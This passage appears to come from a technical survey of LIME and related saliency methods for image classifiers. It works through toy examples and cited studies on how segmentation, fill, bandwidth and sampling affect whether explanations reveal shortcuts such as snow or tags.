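The other case is a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape is bright in the original, the fill is black, and the shape extends over p segments. The score is 1 only when all p are on, which happens in a fraction 1/2^p of all the copies and 1/2^(p−1) of the copies where a particular one of the p is on. The formula then gives each of the p segments a coefficient of 1/2^(p−1). This is 1 if the shape fits inside one segment but only about 0.06 if it covers five, even though hiding any one of those five would take the score from 1 to 0.

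The wide-bandwidth formula may also mislead at other bandwidths. In their 2022 slides, Garreau and Mardaoui plotted one segment's coefficient for a real photograph classifier as they varied the bandwidth between 0 and 1. The coefficient changed sign, so the same segment counted for the prediction at some bandwidths and against it at others.

### The toy classifier

The toy classifier, score = min(1, o + t), is given an image in which the object and the tag are both at full strength (o = 1, t = 1). The object is one segment and the tag is the other, and we assume that the fill removes whatever it covers. With two segments, there are only four possible copies.

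| Object | Tag | Score | Weight, very wide bandwidth | Weight, bandwidth 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 1 | 1 | 0.503 |
| off | on | 1 | 1 | 0.503 |
| off | off | 0 | 1 | 0.000335 |

The wide-bandwidth formula uses only the scores. They average 0.75 over all four copies and 1 over the two in which the tag is on, so the tag's coefficient is 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5. The object's coefficient is the same by symmetry.

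For the default bandwidth we have to solve the regression. The weight of 0.503 in the table comes from a distance of 1 − √(1/2) = 0.293, since exp(−0.293²/0.125) = 0.503. With both segments off the distance is 1, and exp(−1/0.125) = e⁻⁸ = 0.000335. Call these weights w₁ and w₂, and leave out the ridge penalty. The two coefficients must be equal, so the linear model predicts a with nothing on, a + b with one segment on, and a + 2b with both on. The weighted squared error is

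w₂(0 − a)² + 2w₁(1 − a − b)² + (1 − a − 2b)²

and it is smallest when

b = w₂(1 + w₁) / (w₁ + 2w₂ + w₁w₂)

With both weights equal to 1, this is 2/4 = 0.5, which matches the limit formula. With the default weights, it is 0.000504/0.504, or about 0.001.

The coefficients shrink to nearly zero because three of the four copies score 1, and the fourth, which has neither object nor tag and scores 0, has almost no weight. A nearly constant model therefore fits the weighted copies almost perfectly, even though it predicts a score of 0.998 for the fourth.

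Real images have many more segments, which changes the result. If we add eight segments that don't affect the score, for ten in all, the limit at the default bandwidth becomes about 0.42 each for the object and the tag. With 60 segments, it is about 0.49 each. Nearly every copy then has about half its segments off, so hiding both the object and the tag barely affects a copy's weight. The value of 0.001 is therefore relevant to images cut into very few segments. For ordinary photographs, the wide-bandwidth column in the next table is the better guide.

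| Image | LIME, wide bandwidth (object, tag) | LIME, bandwidth 0.25, two segments (object, tag) | Effect of editing the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| o = 1, t = 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.001, 0.001 | removing it: no change |
| o = 0.4, t = 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.0004, 0.6 | removing it: −0.6 |
| o = 0.4, t = 0 | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0 | adding it: +0.6 |
| o = 0, t = 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | adding it: +1 |

In the first row, LIME with a wide bandwidth detects a reliance on the tag that erasing the tag alone would miss. LIME also hides the object in half its copies, and the tag decides the score in those copies, so the tag gets a coefficient of 0.5. That coefficient therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing the tag from this image. In the second row, the wide-bandwidth figure of 0.8 overstates an effect of 0.6 for the same reason.

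Equal coefficients can also come from a different classifier. Suppose the score is 1 when the object and the tag are both visible, and 0 otherwise. This is the shape detector with p = 2, and each segment again gets a coefficient of 0.5. The surrogate explains two-thirds of the variation in the scores for both this classifier and the toy classifier. Only the intercept differs (−0.25 for this classifier and 0.25 for the toy classifier), and the usual display doesn't show it. Someone looking at that display would have to remove the tag from the original image to tell the two apart. Doing so lowers this classifier's score from 1 to 0 but doesn't change the toy classifier's score.

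In the third row, LIME misses the absent tag, as Integrated Gradients did. Filling an empty corner with its own mean colour leaves it empty, so the corner gets 0. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised a related limit with a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No pattern of present and absent segments can explain that prediction, because the tone covers the whole image.

### The husky and wolf experiment

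A small experiment in the 2016 paper helped make LIME famous. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed the photographs through an early layer of the Inception network and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the output. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

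The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. The classifier labeled eight correctly, but it called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves and huskies apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. For the husky on snow, the explanation highlighted patches of the snow. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using.

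| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Thirteen more students named the background after seeing the LIME maps than before. This large change is good evidence that a LIME map can help people find a shortcut when the shortcut occupies its own part of the image and they would recognise it as improper.

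This experiment is much weaker evidence that LIME would uncover a shortcut nobody suspects. The experimenters had introduced the snow shortcut themselves, so they could choose ten photographs that included the two most revealing mistakes. An auditor who didn't know about the shortcut would find a husky on snow only by luck. Snow is also easy to guess, since 12 students named it before they saw any explanation. The experiment had no sound classifier for comparison, so we can't tell how many students would have lost trust in one after seeing a map with some background in it.

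The maps also did not identify the exact feature. According to the paper, the classifier responded to snow or to a light background, and highlighted patches of snow fit both. The difference hardly matters for this experiment, since either would be a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. It would matter to someone who tried to repair the classifier by collecting photographs of wolves on pale sand, because these could help only if the classifier relied on snow itself.

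Everyone in the study saw the photographs first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement could come from a second look. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger version that deals with this problem. They trained a similarly biased husky and wolf classifier and recruited 242 people online, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation or none. A control group saw maps that marked visually striking regions and were unrelated to the classifier. Participants studied images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on new images without any maps. Half the predictions they saw were wrong, so being able to tell wolves from huskies did not help.

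After three rounds of training, people who had seen no maps correctly predicted the classifier's output 62.9% of the time, and the control group did so 61.4% of the time. Accuracy was 84.1% with Grad-CAM, 78.0% with SmoothGrad and 78.1% with occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time. Only these three of the six methods tested did significantly better than no maps. So the improvement was not just a result of giving people something extra to look at. Colin and colleagues did not test LIME, but a similar benefit is plausible because occlusion is the most similar to LIME of the methods they used.

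The 2016 paper did test LIME's accuracy more strictly, but on text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of product reviews that could use at most about ten words in any one review, then checked how many of those words LIME recovered. On average, LIME found over 90% of them. This is easier with text than with photographs, because words are already separate and LIME can delete one without needing a replacement.

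A small re-creation of the husky experiment showed the absent-feature problem. In the bachelor's thesis *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) trained a classifier on 20 photographs with the same bias and used LIME to explain three predictions. LIME highlighted snow for a wolf on snow and for a husky on snow, which the classifier took for a wolf. For a husky without snow, every coefficient was exactly zero. The classifier recognised a husky by the lack of white at the bottom of the picture, and grey fill could not add white, so it labelled all 5,000 copies "husky". The coefficients were zero, not just small, because the surrogate was fitted to these labels instead of to scores. Fitting it to scores might have highlighted some patches, but none of them could have been snow.

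## How segments, fill and sampling change a LIME result

Before LIME fits its linear model, the user or the software's defaults determine how to divide the image into segments, what replaces a hidden segment, and how many altered copies to make. Any of these choices can hide a feature the classifier relies on or make an irrelevant one look important.

### Segments

LIME's coefficients for Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector depend heavily on how the image is segmented. If the shape is split among p segments, each gets a coefficient of only about 1/2^(p−1). Moving a border by a few pixels can therefore reduce a coefficient from 1 to 0.5, even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second segment.

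The toy classifier, score = min(1, o + t), shows what this does to a shortcut. Take the image with o = 1 and t = 1, and suppose the classifier recognises the tag only when all of it is visible. With a wide bandwidth, the coefficients depend on the number of pieces into which the segmentation cuts the tag:

| Pieces of tag | Object's coefficient | Coefficient of each piece of tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
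| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The classifier and the image are the same in every row, but by the third row LIME makes the classifier appear to rely almost entirely on the object. Adding up the tag's four pieces doesn't fix this, because at 0.06 each they total only about 0.25. The total would stay at 0.5 if each quarter of the tag contributed a quarter of its effect, but an auditor can't know in advance whether a classifier responds to the tag that way.

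Many pages in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned office documents, carry an identification code specific to the type of document. Earlier researchers found that obscuring these codes makes classifiers much less accurate. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the collection and ran LIME with several segmentations. One used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. Another used SLIC, a common algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position into compact patches. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important segment on 15 of 60 sampled pages. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39.

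Telnoff and colleagues think SLIC merged the code with the background around it. Merging alone shouldn't have this effect, because hiding a segment that contains the whole code also hides the code. Splitting the code across segments could, and so could random variation between runs. The comparison also favours the text boxes, because the 15 pages were chosen using them. Even so, an auditor who had used only SLIC would probably have missed the shortcut on most of those pages.

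Another advantage of text boxes is that LIME never blacks out the rest of the page. When Telnoff and colleagues made the rest of the page one extra segment, a measure of the explanations' accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.18. The measure starts from a page with every segment hidden and tracks how quickly the classifier's score recovers as the most important segments return. The two starting pages differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the benefit of text boxes came from leaving the paper white.

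In comparisons on photographs, segmentation also matters, but the best method differs from one comparison to another. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 photographs and three classifiers. They hid each image's pixels in steps, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and took the difference between the classifier's average scores. A larger difference means a better map. Replacing a square grid with SLIC raised LIME's average from 15.0 to 17.4 percentage points. Replacing LIME with SHAP or RISE, which also hide segments, made less difference. On the grid, all three scored between 14.6 and 15.8. On the scanned documents, however, a plain 4 × 4 grid gave more repeatable rankings than SLIC.

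Some studies judge segmentations by whether LIME agrees with people, which is a poor test of reliance. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, 2019) used 85 images of blood cells that a classifier had correctly labelled as infected with malaria. They measured the overlap between LIME's top segment and the area a person had marked as the sign of infection, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.52 with quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed, the best alternative. But they had tuned the alternatives to maximise this overlap. If the classifier had relied on a stain elsewhere on the slide, an accurate explanation would have scored close to zero.

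### Segments from a model or drawn by hand

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaced the older segmentation algorithms with Segment Anything, a large model trained to outline the objects in a picture. It compared Segment Anything with four of those algorithms on 100 photographs, with settings adjusted so that all five produced similar numbers of segments. Hiding the segments that LIME highlighted changed the prediction for 72 photographs with Segment Anything and for 33 to 44 with the others. Showing only the highlighted segments preserved the prediction for 77 photographs with Segment Anything, no better than the 79 with the best older algorithm. The highlighted areas were also somewhat larger with Segment Anything, which may explain part of its lead in the hiding test.

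In a survey of 87 people, explanations based on Segment Anything averaged 4.16 out of 5, and the next best averaged 3.25. The participants rated how intuitive the explanations seemed, so this result has the same weakness as the overlap with hand-marked cells.

Knab and colleagues discard segments smaller than 500 pixels and add their area to the nearest remaining segment, which could hide small shortcuts. A tag 22 pixels square covers only 484 pixels. If it sits next to a dog, the dog's segment could absorb it and get credit for both.

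A user who already suspects a feature can draw the segment by hand. In *LIMEcraft*, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) present a tool that lets the user outline a region or upload a mask, then subdivides the areas inside and outside it without crossing the outline. They recommend it for partly hidden objects and for medical images, where neighbouring organs can have nearly the same brightness. In a test on ten images of handwritten digits, adding strong noise changed the explanations less when a person had outlined the digit than when an algorithm had done all the segmentation.

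Hryniewska and colleagues also warn that people won't mark something they haven't noticed or don't expect to matter. Drawing segments by hand therefore does little to uncover an unsuspected shortcut. If the tag is already suspected, a hand-drawn segment keeps it in one piece, but editing the tag out and comparing the scores is a more direct test.

### Features without an outline

Blur, lighting and overall hue can cover the whole image, so, like the sepia tone of the "retro" photographs, they have no segment of their own. Suppose a classifier's score is the average redness of the image. Because this classifier is linear, a segment's coefficient is the amount the score falls when LIME fills in that segment alone. LIME's default fill replaces each segment with its own mean colour, which leaves the average redness unchanged, so every coefficient is zero even though the classifier responds only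 to redness. A black fill gives each segment a positive coefficient that grows with its size and redness. LIME would then highlight the biggest, reddest objects, and a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier recognises those objects.

LIMEcraft partly makes up for this by letting users change a region's colour, shape or position and see how the prediction changes. Hryniewska and colleagues tried it on a photograph of a mole that a classifier had labelled as a common benign type with a probability of 54.8%. Recolouring the mole changed the prediction to another benign condition, with a probability of 99.8%. Removing hairs from the photograph lowered the original label's probability to 33.5% and made melanoma the top prediction. The hair result is more worrying because hair has no bearing on the diagnosis. However, they tested only one photograph here, the classifier's accuracy was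 only 64.6%, and whatever replaced the hairs may also have affected the score.

These edits are targeted, and their results come from comparing predictions directly, without LIME's linear model. Twenty people who tried the tool disagreed about whether the edits made a classifier's weaknesses easier to find. They most valued being able to choose their own segments and interact with the explanation.

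### Fills that leave evidence behind

A perfect fill would remove the feature underneath and add nothing. A fill that closely resembles what it covers gives a coefficient near zero, and partial resemblance also lowers the coefficient. In the toy image with o = 0.4 and t = 1, the tag's wide-bandwidth coefficient drops from 0.8 to 0.3 if the fill leaves half the tag's strength, as blurring a watermark might.

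Changing the fill colour doesn't always help. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tested eight rules for choosing the fill colour on a photograph of a band-aid, including the segment's mean colour, the whole image's mean colour and black. No rule made the band-aid the most important segment, although the classifier's gradients suggested that it influenced the prediction. They point out that a fill can fail because its colour is too similar to the original, or because the segment's outline still reveals what was there.

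Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how much evidence various fills leave. In 1,000 photographs of birds, they used a separate network to find the bird's outline, replaced everything inside it, and checked how often a classifier still named the right kind of bird. One of the fills came from an inpainter, a network trained to complete missing parts of photographs with plausible content.

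| What replaced the bird | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring left enough for the classifier to name the bird in more than a quarter of the photographs. A method that blurs regions to test them would therefore understate how much the classifier relies on the bird. But a fill that leads to fewer correct names isn't always better. Some types of bird appear mostly against certain backgrounds, so a classifier might name a few correctly even after a perfect removal. Noise may lead to the fewest correct names because it also disrupts recognition of the rest of the picture.

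### Fills that add something new

A fill can also make the background look important when it isn't. The classifier recognised a freight car in one of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs with a score of 0.832. When LIME covered much of the background with grey, the score fell to 0.003, even though the car was still visible. LIME's regression attributes that drop to the hidden background segments. The score fell less when an inpainter filled the same gaps with realistic scenery, so most of the drop was probably a response to the grey patches rather than to the missing background.

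Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 such copies, made from 200 photographs, and found that the classifier assigned about 20.5% of them to just three of its 1,000 labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods (a frilly grey mushroom). When this happens, the score for the original label may be close to zero whichever segments are visible, so the regression has little real variation to explain.

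### Inpainting the hidden segments

Agarwal and Nguyen's remedy, LIME-G, fills each copy's hidden segments using an inpainter called DeepFill instead of painting them grey, and otherwise works like LIME. They compared the two methods on 2,000 photographs. In one test, they used each map to draw a box around the main object, and 28.1% of the boxes were wrong with LIME and 26.6% with LIME-G. In another, they blanked out pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, and averaged the classifier's score over the process. A lower average is better because the score should fall quickly when important pixels are removed. The average was 0.136 for LIME and 0.117 for LIME-G. On a third measure, the two methods were about equal.

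These gains are small, and the tests aren't ideal for studying shortcuts. The box test assumes that the classifier relies on the object, and the blanking test uses the kind of unnatural image that LIME-G was designed to avoid.

Inpainters can also redraw what they are supposed to remove. Lindl and colleagues developed LILI, a version of LIME that uses a newer inpainter, LaMa. In one photograph, the segments covered three rose hips but left traces of their edges, and LaMa redrew the rose hips from those traces. Widening the hidden area by a few pixels solved the problem.

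The same ability could hide a shortcut. In the photographs of huskies and wolves, an inpainter would probably fill a hidden patch of snow with more snow, because the visible patches around it are snowy. Most copies would then keep their snowy background, and LIME would give the snow little weight. An inpainter trained on X-rays that all have a hospital tag in the corner might likewise replace a hidden tag with a new one.

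It is also unclear how much of LIME-G's improvement came from realism. Lindl and colleagues compared altered copies with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how differently two sets of images activate a network; lower values mean more realistic images. LILI scored 6.7, LIME's ordinary mean-colour fill scored 30.5 and LIME-G scored 56.5, so by this measure LIME-G's copies were less realistic than those filled with mean colours. The earlier study compared LIME-G with grey patches rather than mean colours, so the two results don't directly conflict.

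LILI's explanations were slightly better than LIME's on a test that crops the photograph to the highlighted area and checks whether the classifier still recognises it. LILI at its best setting averaged −1.82 over 100 photographs and LIME averaged −1.63 (lower is better). This gap is small compared with the variation between photographs. LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation, LIME-G about 9 and LIME about 4.

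### Sampling

The number of segments strongly affects how much LIME's maps vary between runs on the same image. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME five times on each of 1,000 photographs, with 500 copies per run. The average rank correlation between the resulting maps was 0.57 with 50 segments but only 0.16 with 150, so a single map made with 150 segments was largely the product of chance.

Telnoff and colleagues found a similar effect of segment count on documents. The correlation between runs was 0.98 for a 4 × 4 grid and 0.93 for text boxes alone. When they combined the text boxes with increasingly fine grids, it fell as low as 0.62. Quickshift had the lowest value, 0.43. Separating a small tag from its surroundings therefore requires small segments, which need many more copies than large ones to give stable results.

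More copies improve LIME's results, up to a point. In Pihlgren and Främling's comparison, LIME's average quality was 6.8 percentage points with 50 copies, 24.1 with 400, and 25.8 with 4,000 or more. The score with 50 copies was so low because the images had about 49 segments. Including the intercept, the regression had to estimate about 50 numbers from 50 copies, which left no extra copies to average out the noise. RISE, which averages the scores of the copies in which a segment is visible, reached 16.0 with the same 50 copies.

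The evidence on whether inpainting makes LIME more stable is mixed. In Agarwal and Nguyen's test, LIME-G raised the rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.67 with 50 segments and from 0.16 to 0.38 with 150. Lindl and colleagues found the reverse. They ran each method ten times on 100 photographs and compared the rankings of the top ten segments. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89 for LIME, 0.85 for LILI and 0.72 for LIME-G. They suggest that inpainting adds variation because the content it generates in one segment depends on which other segments are hidden, while a mean colour is always the same. Agarwal and Nguyen used grey fill and compared whole maps, and either difference could have made ordinary LIME look less stable in their test.

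Several variants of LIME are designed to reduce the randomness. S-LIME uses a statistical test to determine how many copies it needs. BayLIME adds prior knowledge about which segments matter. SLICE removes segments whose effect looks spurious and adapts how it alters the image. GLIME samples mostly nearby copies instead of giving distant copies tiny weights, and Tan and colleagues, who developed it, report that it needs far fewer copies to reach a stable result.

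Knab and colleagues compared LIME with S-LIME, BayLIME and GLIME on their 100 photographs, using 256 copies each time. Over 16 repeated runs, the coefficients' average standard deviation was between 0.010 and 0.012 for every combination of variant and segmentation. The choice of segmentation affected the accuracy tests much more than the choice of variant did. The comparison was an undemanding test of the variants, because the photographs averaged only about 21 segments and BayLIME ran without prior knowledge. Still, when an image has few segments, the variants seem to have little randomness to remove.

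A stable result can also be wrong. For the classifier that measures redness, LIME with its default fill returns zero for every segment in every run, however many copies it uses. An auditor learns more by repeating the analysis with a different segmentation and a different fill, since a coefficient that persists under both changes is less likely to be an artefact of either. Even then, the auditor cannot rule out deliberate deception, because a developer can build a biased classifier that looks harmless under LIME.

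## Gradients and LIME as approximations of the same function

LIME hides patches of an image and gradient methods differentiate the score, but Han and colleagues showed that eight popular methods from both groups do the same kind of calculation. Each approximates the classifier near one image with a linear model and reports that model's coefficients. The methods differ in which altered copies of the image they use and in how they measure the linear model's error. These two differences are enough to explain why the same tag on the same image can get a score of 0, 0.08 or 0.5.

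### Local function approximation

Let f be the classifier, x₀ the image and G a set of simple models, here the linear ones. We make altered copies of the image by combining x₀ with random noise ξ from a distribution Z. Local function approximation then picks

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z

g* is the simple model with the smallest expected error over the copies. The user has to choose the neighbourhood Z, the loss ℓ and the set of simple models G. A loss is valid only if an expected error of zero means that f and g agree on every copy.

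Three of the eight methods need an introduction. Occlusion hides one feature at a time and records how far the score falls:

occlusion_i = f(x₀) − f(x₀ with feature i hidden)

This is the paired test of reliance, with a fill in place of a careful edit.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. Imagine the features of an image arriving on a blank canvas one by one, in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it arrives, taken over all possible orders. Trying every order is impractical with many features, so KernelSHAP fits a linear model to copies with segments hidden at random, as LIME does. It weights the copies differently, however. A copy with k of the M segments visible gets the weight

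(M − 1) / ( C(M, k) · k · (M − k) )

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly on the original image and on the copy with everything hidden. LIME at its default bandwidth gives that empty copy a weight of 0.0003. With 60 segments, KernelSHAP also gives all the copies with one segment hidden about 15 times the combined weight of all the copies with half hidden, whereas LIME's coin tosses produce almost nothing but half-hidden copies.

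Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proposed C-LIME in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to every pixel instead of hiding segments, then fits an ordinary linear regression with no sample weights or ridge penalty.

| Method | How it alters the image | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise to the pixels | gradient matching |
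| Plain gradient | the same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | gradient matching |
| C-LIME | adds Gaussian noise to the pixels | squared error |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | dims the whole image by a random factor from 0 to 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | the same, with a factor just below 1 | gradient matching |
| LIME | hides random segments, favouring copies close to the original | squared error |
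| KernelSHAP | hides random segments, with Shapley weights | squared error |
| Occlusion | hides one feature at a time | squared error in the change of score |

### Gradient matching, and what falls outside

Squared error compares the two models' scores. Gradient matching compares their slopes:

ℓ = ‖ ∇f − ∇g ‖²

where both gradients are with respect to the noise ξ. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the best it can do is to take the mean of the classifier's gradients over all the copies. With Gaussian noise, that mean is SmoothGrad. For Integrated Gradients, each copy is the image multiplied by a factor ξ, and the chain rule therefore multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Averaging over factors from 0 to 1 gives the Integrated Gradients formula with a black baseline. Matching slopes leaves the linear model's intercept open, and Han and colleagues suggest setting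 it to the score on a black image.

Guided backpropagation does not fit the framework because it changes the rules of backpropagation. Two networks with identical outputs can then get different maps, so the map can't approximate the function they share. Maps of absolute values don't fit either, since they can't reproduce a negative weight.

Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM, because they say its maps are independent of the model. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 randomisation tests, in which Grad-CAM's maps changed when the model's weights did. A simpler reason to exclude it is that Grad-CAM weights the filters of the last convolutional layer, so its scores are not the coefficients of a linear model of the image.

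According to Han and colleagues, even LIME as first proposed is not strictly function approximation, although the idea came from LIME. The classifier takes pixel values and the surrogate takes a list of zeros and ones, so they cannot be the same function, even if the classifier is linear. They add that LIME's software does not set aside any copies for testing the surrogate, so the surrogate can overfit when there are few copies.

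Han and colleagues check whether each method returns the classifier's weights when the classifier is linear, as it should. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the input value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three for continuous inputs such as pixels, along with versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input that leave out the multiplication.

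That advice does not apply to shortcuts, because a linear classifier never saturates. The check therefore cannot reveal the problem that saturation causes in the toy classifier, where the tag has a gradient of 0.

### Where the two families meet

C-LIME uses only scores and SmoothGrad uses only gradients, yet Agarwal and colleagues proved that they converge to the same map as the number of noisy copies grows, provided the noise is the same. For noise with variance σ², both give pixel i the value

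cov( f(a), a_i ) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the image. The proof for SmoothGrad rests on Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables by which this ratio equals the average derivative of f. In principle, then, someone could obtain a SmoothGrad map of a classifier that runs on another company's server.

The number of perturbed copies needed makes that unrealistic for photographs. C-LIME has to estimate a coefficient for every pixel value, and an unpenalised regression needs at least as many copies as coefficients. For a colour image 224 pixels square, that means at least about 150,000 copies, while SmoothGrad needs about 50. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary LIME for images, which hides segments of the image.

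Garreau and Mardaoui connect ordinary LIME to a different gradient method, Integrated Gradients. They approximate real networks by linear functions, using each pixel's average gradient along a straight path between the filled image and the original as its weight. Putting those averages into their formula for LIME's coefficients on a linear classifier gives the Integrated Gradients attributions summed over each segment, with the filled image as the baseline.

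To see how good the approximation is, they compared the five segments that each method ranked highest in each of 1,000 images per network. They divided the number of segments on both lists by the number on at least one. A perfect match gives 1, and chance gives about 0.05 on large photographs.

| Network | Images | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | small (32 × 32) | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | small | 0.81 |
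| 12 layers | small | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | large photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | large photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | large photographs | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 means the two lists share between two and three of their five segments. That is far above chance, but an auditor could still find a tag on one list and not on the other. Even where the lists matched, the coefficients differed considerably. The connection between gradients and LIME disappears for a random forest, whose gradients are all zero.

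### The toy classifier's nine answers

The toy classifier, score = min(1, o + t), shows how much the methods' results can differ. The next table gives the results for the image with the object and the tag both at full strength (o = 1, t = 1). The object and the tag get the same number as each other in every row.

| Method | Tag's score | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | effect of a tiny change in the tag |
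| Gradient times input | 0 | the same, times the tag's strength |
| Occlusion | 0 | fall in the score when only the tag goes |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | 0.08 | average sensitivity to the tag when both features vary randomly |
| C-LIME, noise 0.5 | 0.08 | slope of the best linear fit to the same noisy copies |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.5 | tag's share of the rise from a blank image when both features fade in together |
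| KernelSHAP | 0.5 | average effect of the tag's arrival over both possible orders |
| LIME, wide bandwidth | 0.5 | average effect of showing the tag when a coin toss decides whether the object is visible |
| LIME, bandwidth 0.25, two segments | 0.001 | slope of a linear fit that almost ignores the copy with both hidden |

The figure of 0.08 comes from adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature, much more than the SmoothGrad paper recommends. The sum o + t then drops from 2 to below 1 in about 8% of the noisy copies. The slope is 1 in those copies and 0 in the rest.

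KernelSHAP's 0.5 is the average of what the tag adds to the score in the two possible orders. Adding the tag first raises the score from 0 to 1, and adding it second changes nothing. KernelSHAP and LIME fit linear models to the same four copies here. The gap between 0.5 and LIME's 0.001 comes entirely from the weight on the empty copy, which is infinite in KernelSHAP and nearly zero in LIME.

Each number is correct for what it measures. Occlusion shows whether erasing the tag would change this prediction, but its score of 0 would mislead someone who wants to know whether the classifier relies on the tag at all. Either of the scores of 0.5 is a better answer to that question.

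The methods that give 0.5 here can give different scores in other cases. With a weaker object (o = 0.4, t = 1), KernelSHAP and wide-bandwidth LIME both give the tag 0.8, while Integrated Gradients gives it 0.71. KernelSHAP and LIME differ when a shape spans several segments. If a detector needs all five segments of a shape, KernelSHAP gives each segment 0.2, compared with 0.06 from LIME. But when a tag in four pieces appears beside a full-strength object, KernelSHAP gives the object 0.8 and each piece of the tag 0.05, slightly less than LIME gives each piece.

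### No free lunch

Han and colleagues proved that no explanation of this kind can be accurate everywhere unless the classifier is as simple as the explanation. Let f be the classifier, G the class of models used as explanations, and d(f, G) the largest error over all possible inputs of the best model in G. If an explanation g* fits f well on one neighbourhood of an image, there is always another neighbourhood of the same image on which its largest error is at least d(f, G).

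To prove this, we choose as the new neighbourhood the points on the straight line from the image to the input on which g* is most wrong. This neighbourhood includes that input, where the error is at least d(f, G), because even the best model in G has an error that large on some input.

For the toy classifier, d(f, G) is 0.25 if we measure error as the absolute difference in score. The linear models behind the table show the trade-off:

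- The plain gradient's model is a constant 1. It is exact near the image and wrong by 1 on a blank image.
- The model for Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP is 0.5o + 0.5t. It is exact on the full image and the blank one, and wrong by 0.5 when only one feature is present.
- Wide-bandwidth LIME's model is 0.25 + 0.5o + 0.5t. It is wrong by 0.25 on all four copies, and no linear model has a smaller worst error.

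The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the bad neighbourhood may consist of images that nobody cares about. The accompanying experiments matter more in practice. Han and colleagues explained neural networks trained on tables of life-expectancy and credit data, then changed the inputs that each method had ranked as least important. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when they replaced those inputs with zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added noise. Tests that blank out pixels, including several used to compare versions of LIME, will therefore tend to favour methods that also blank out pixels.

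### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They considered results to conflict when the methods gave different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers.

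Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement on 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked segments in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.90), while the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were unrelated (0.001). This fits the framework, because LIME and KernelSHAP both hide segments, whereas Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad alter the image in different ways and only Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel's value. Part of the contrast must come from the units, since rankings of a few outlined objects are more likely to match than rankings of tens of thousands of noisy pixels.

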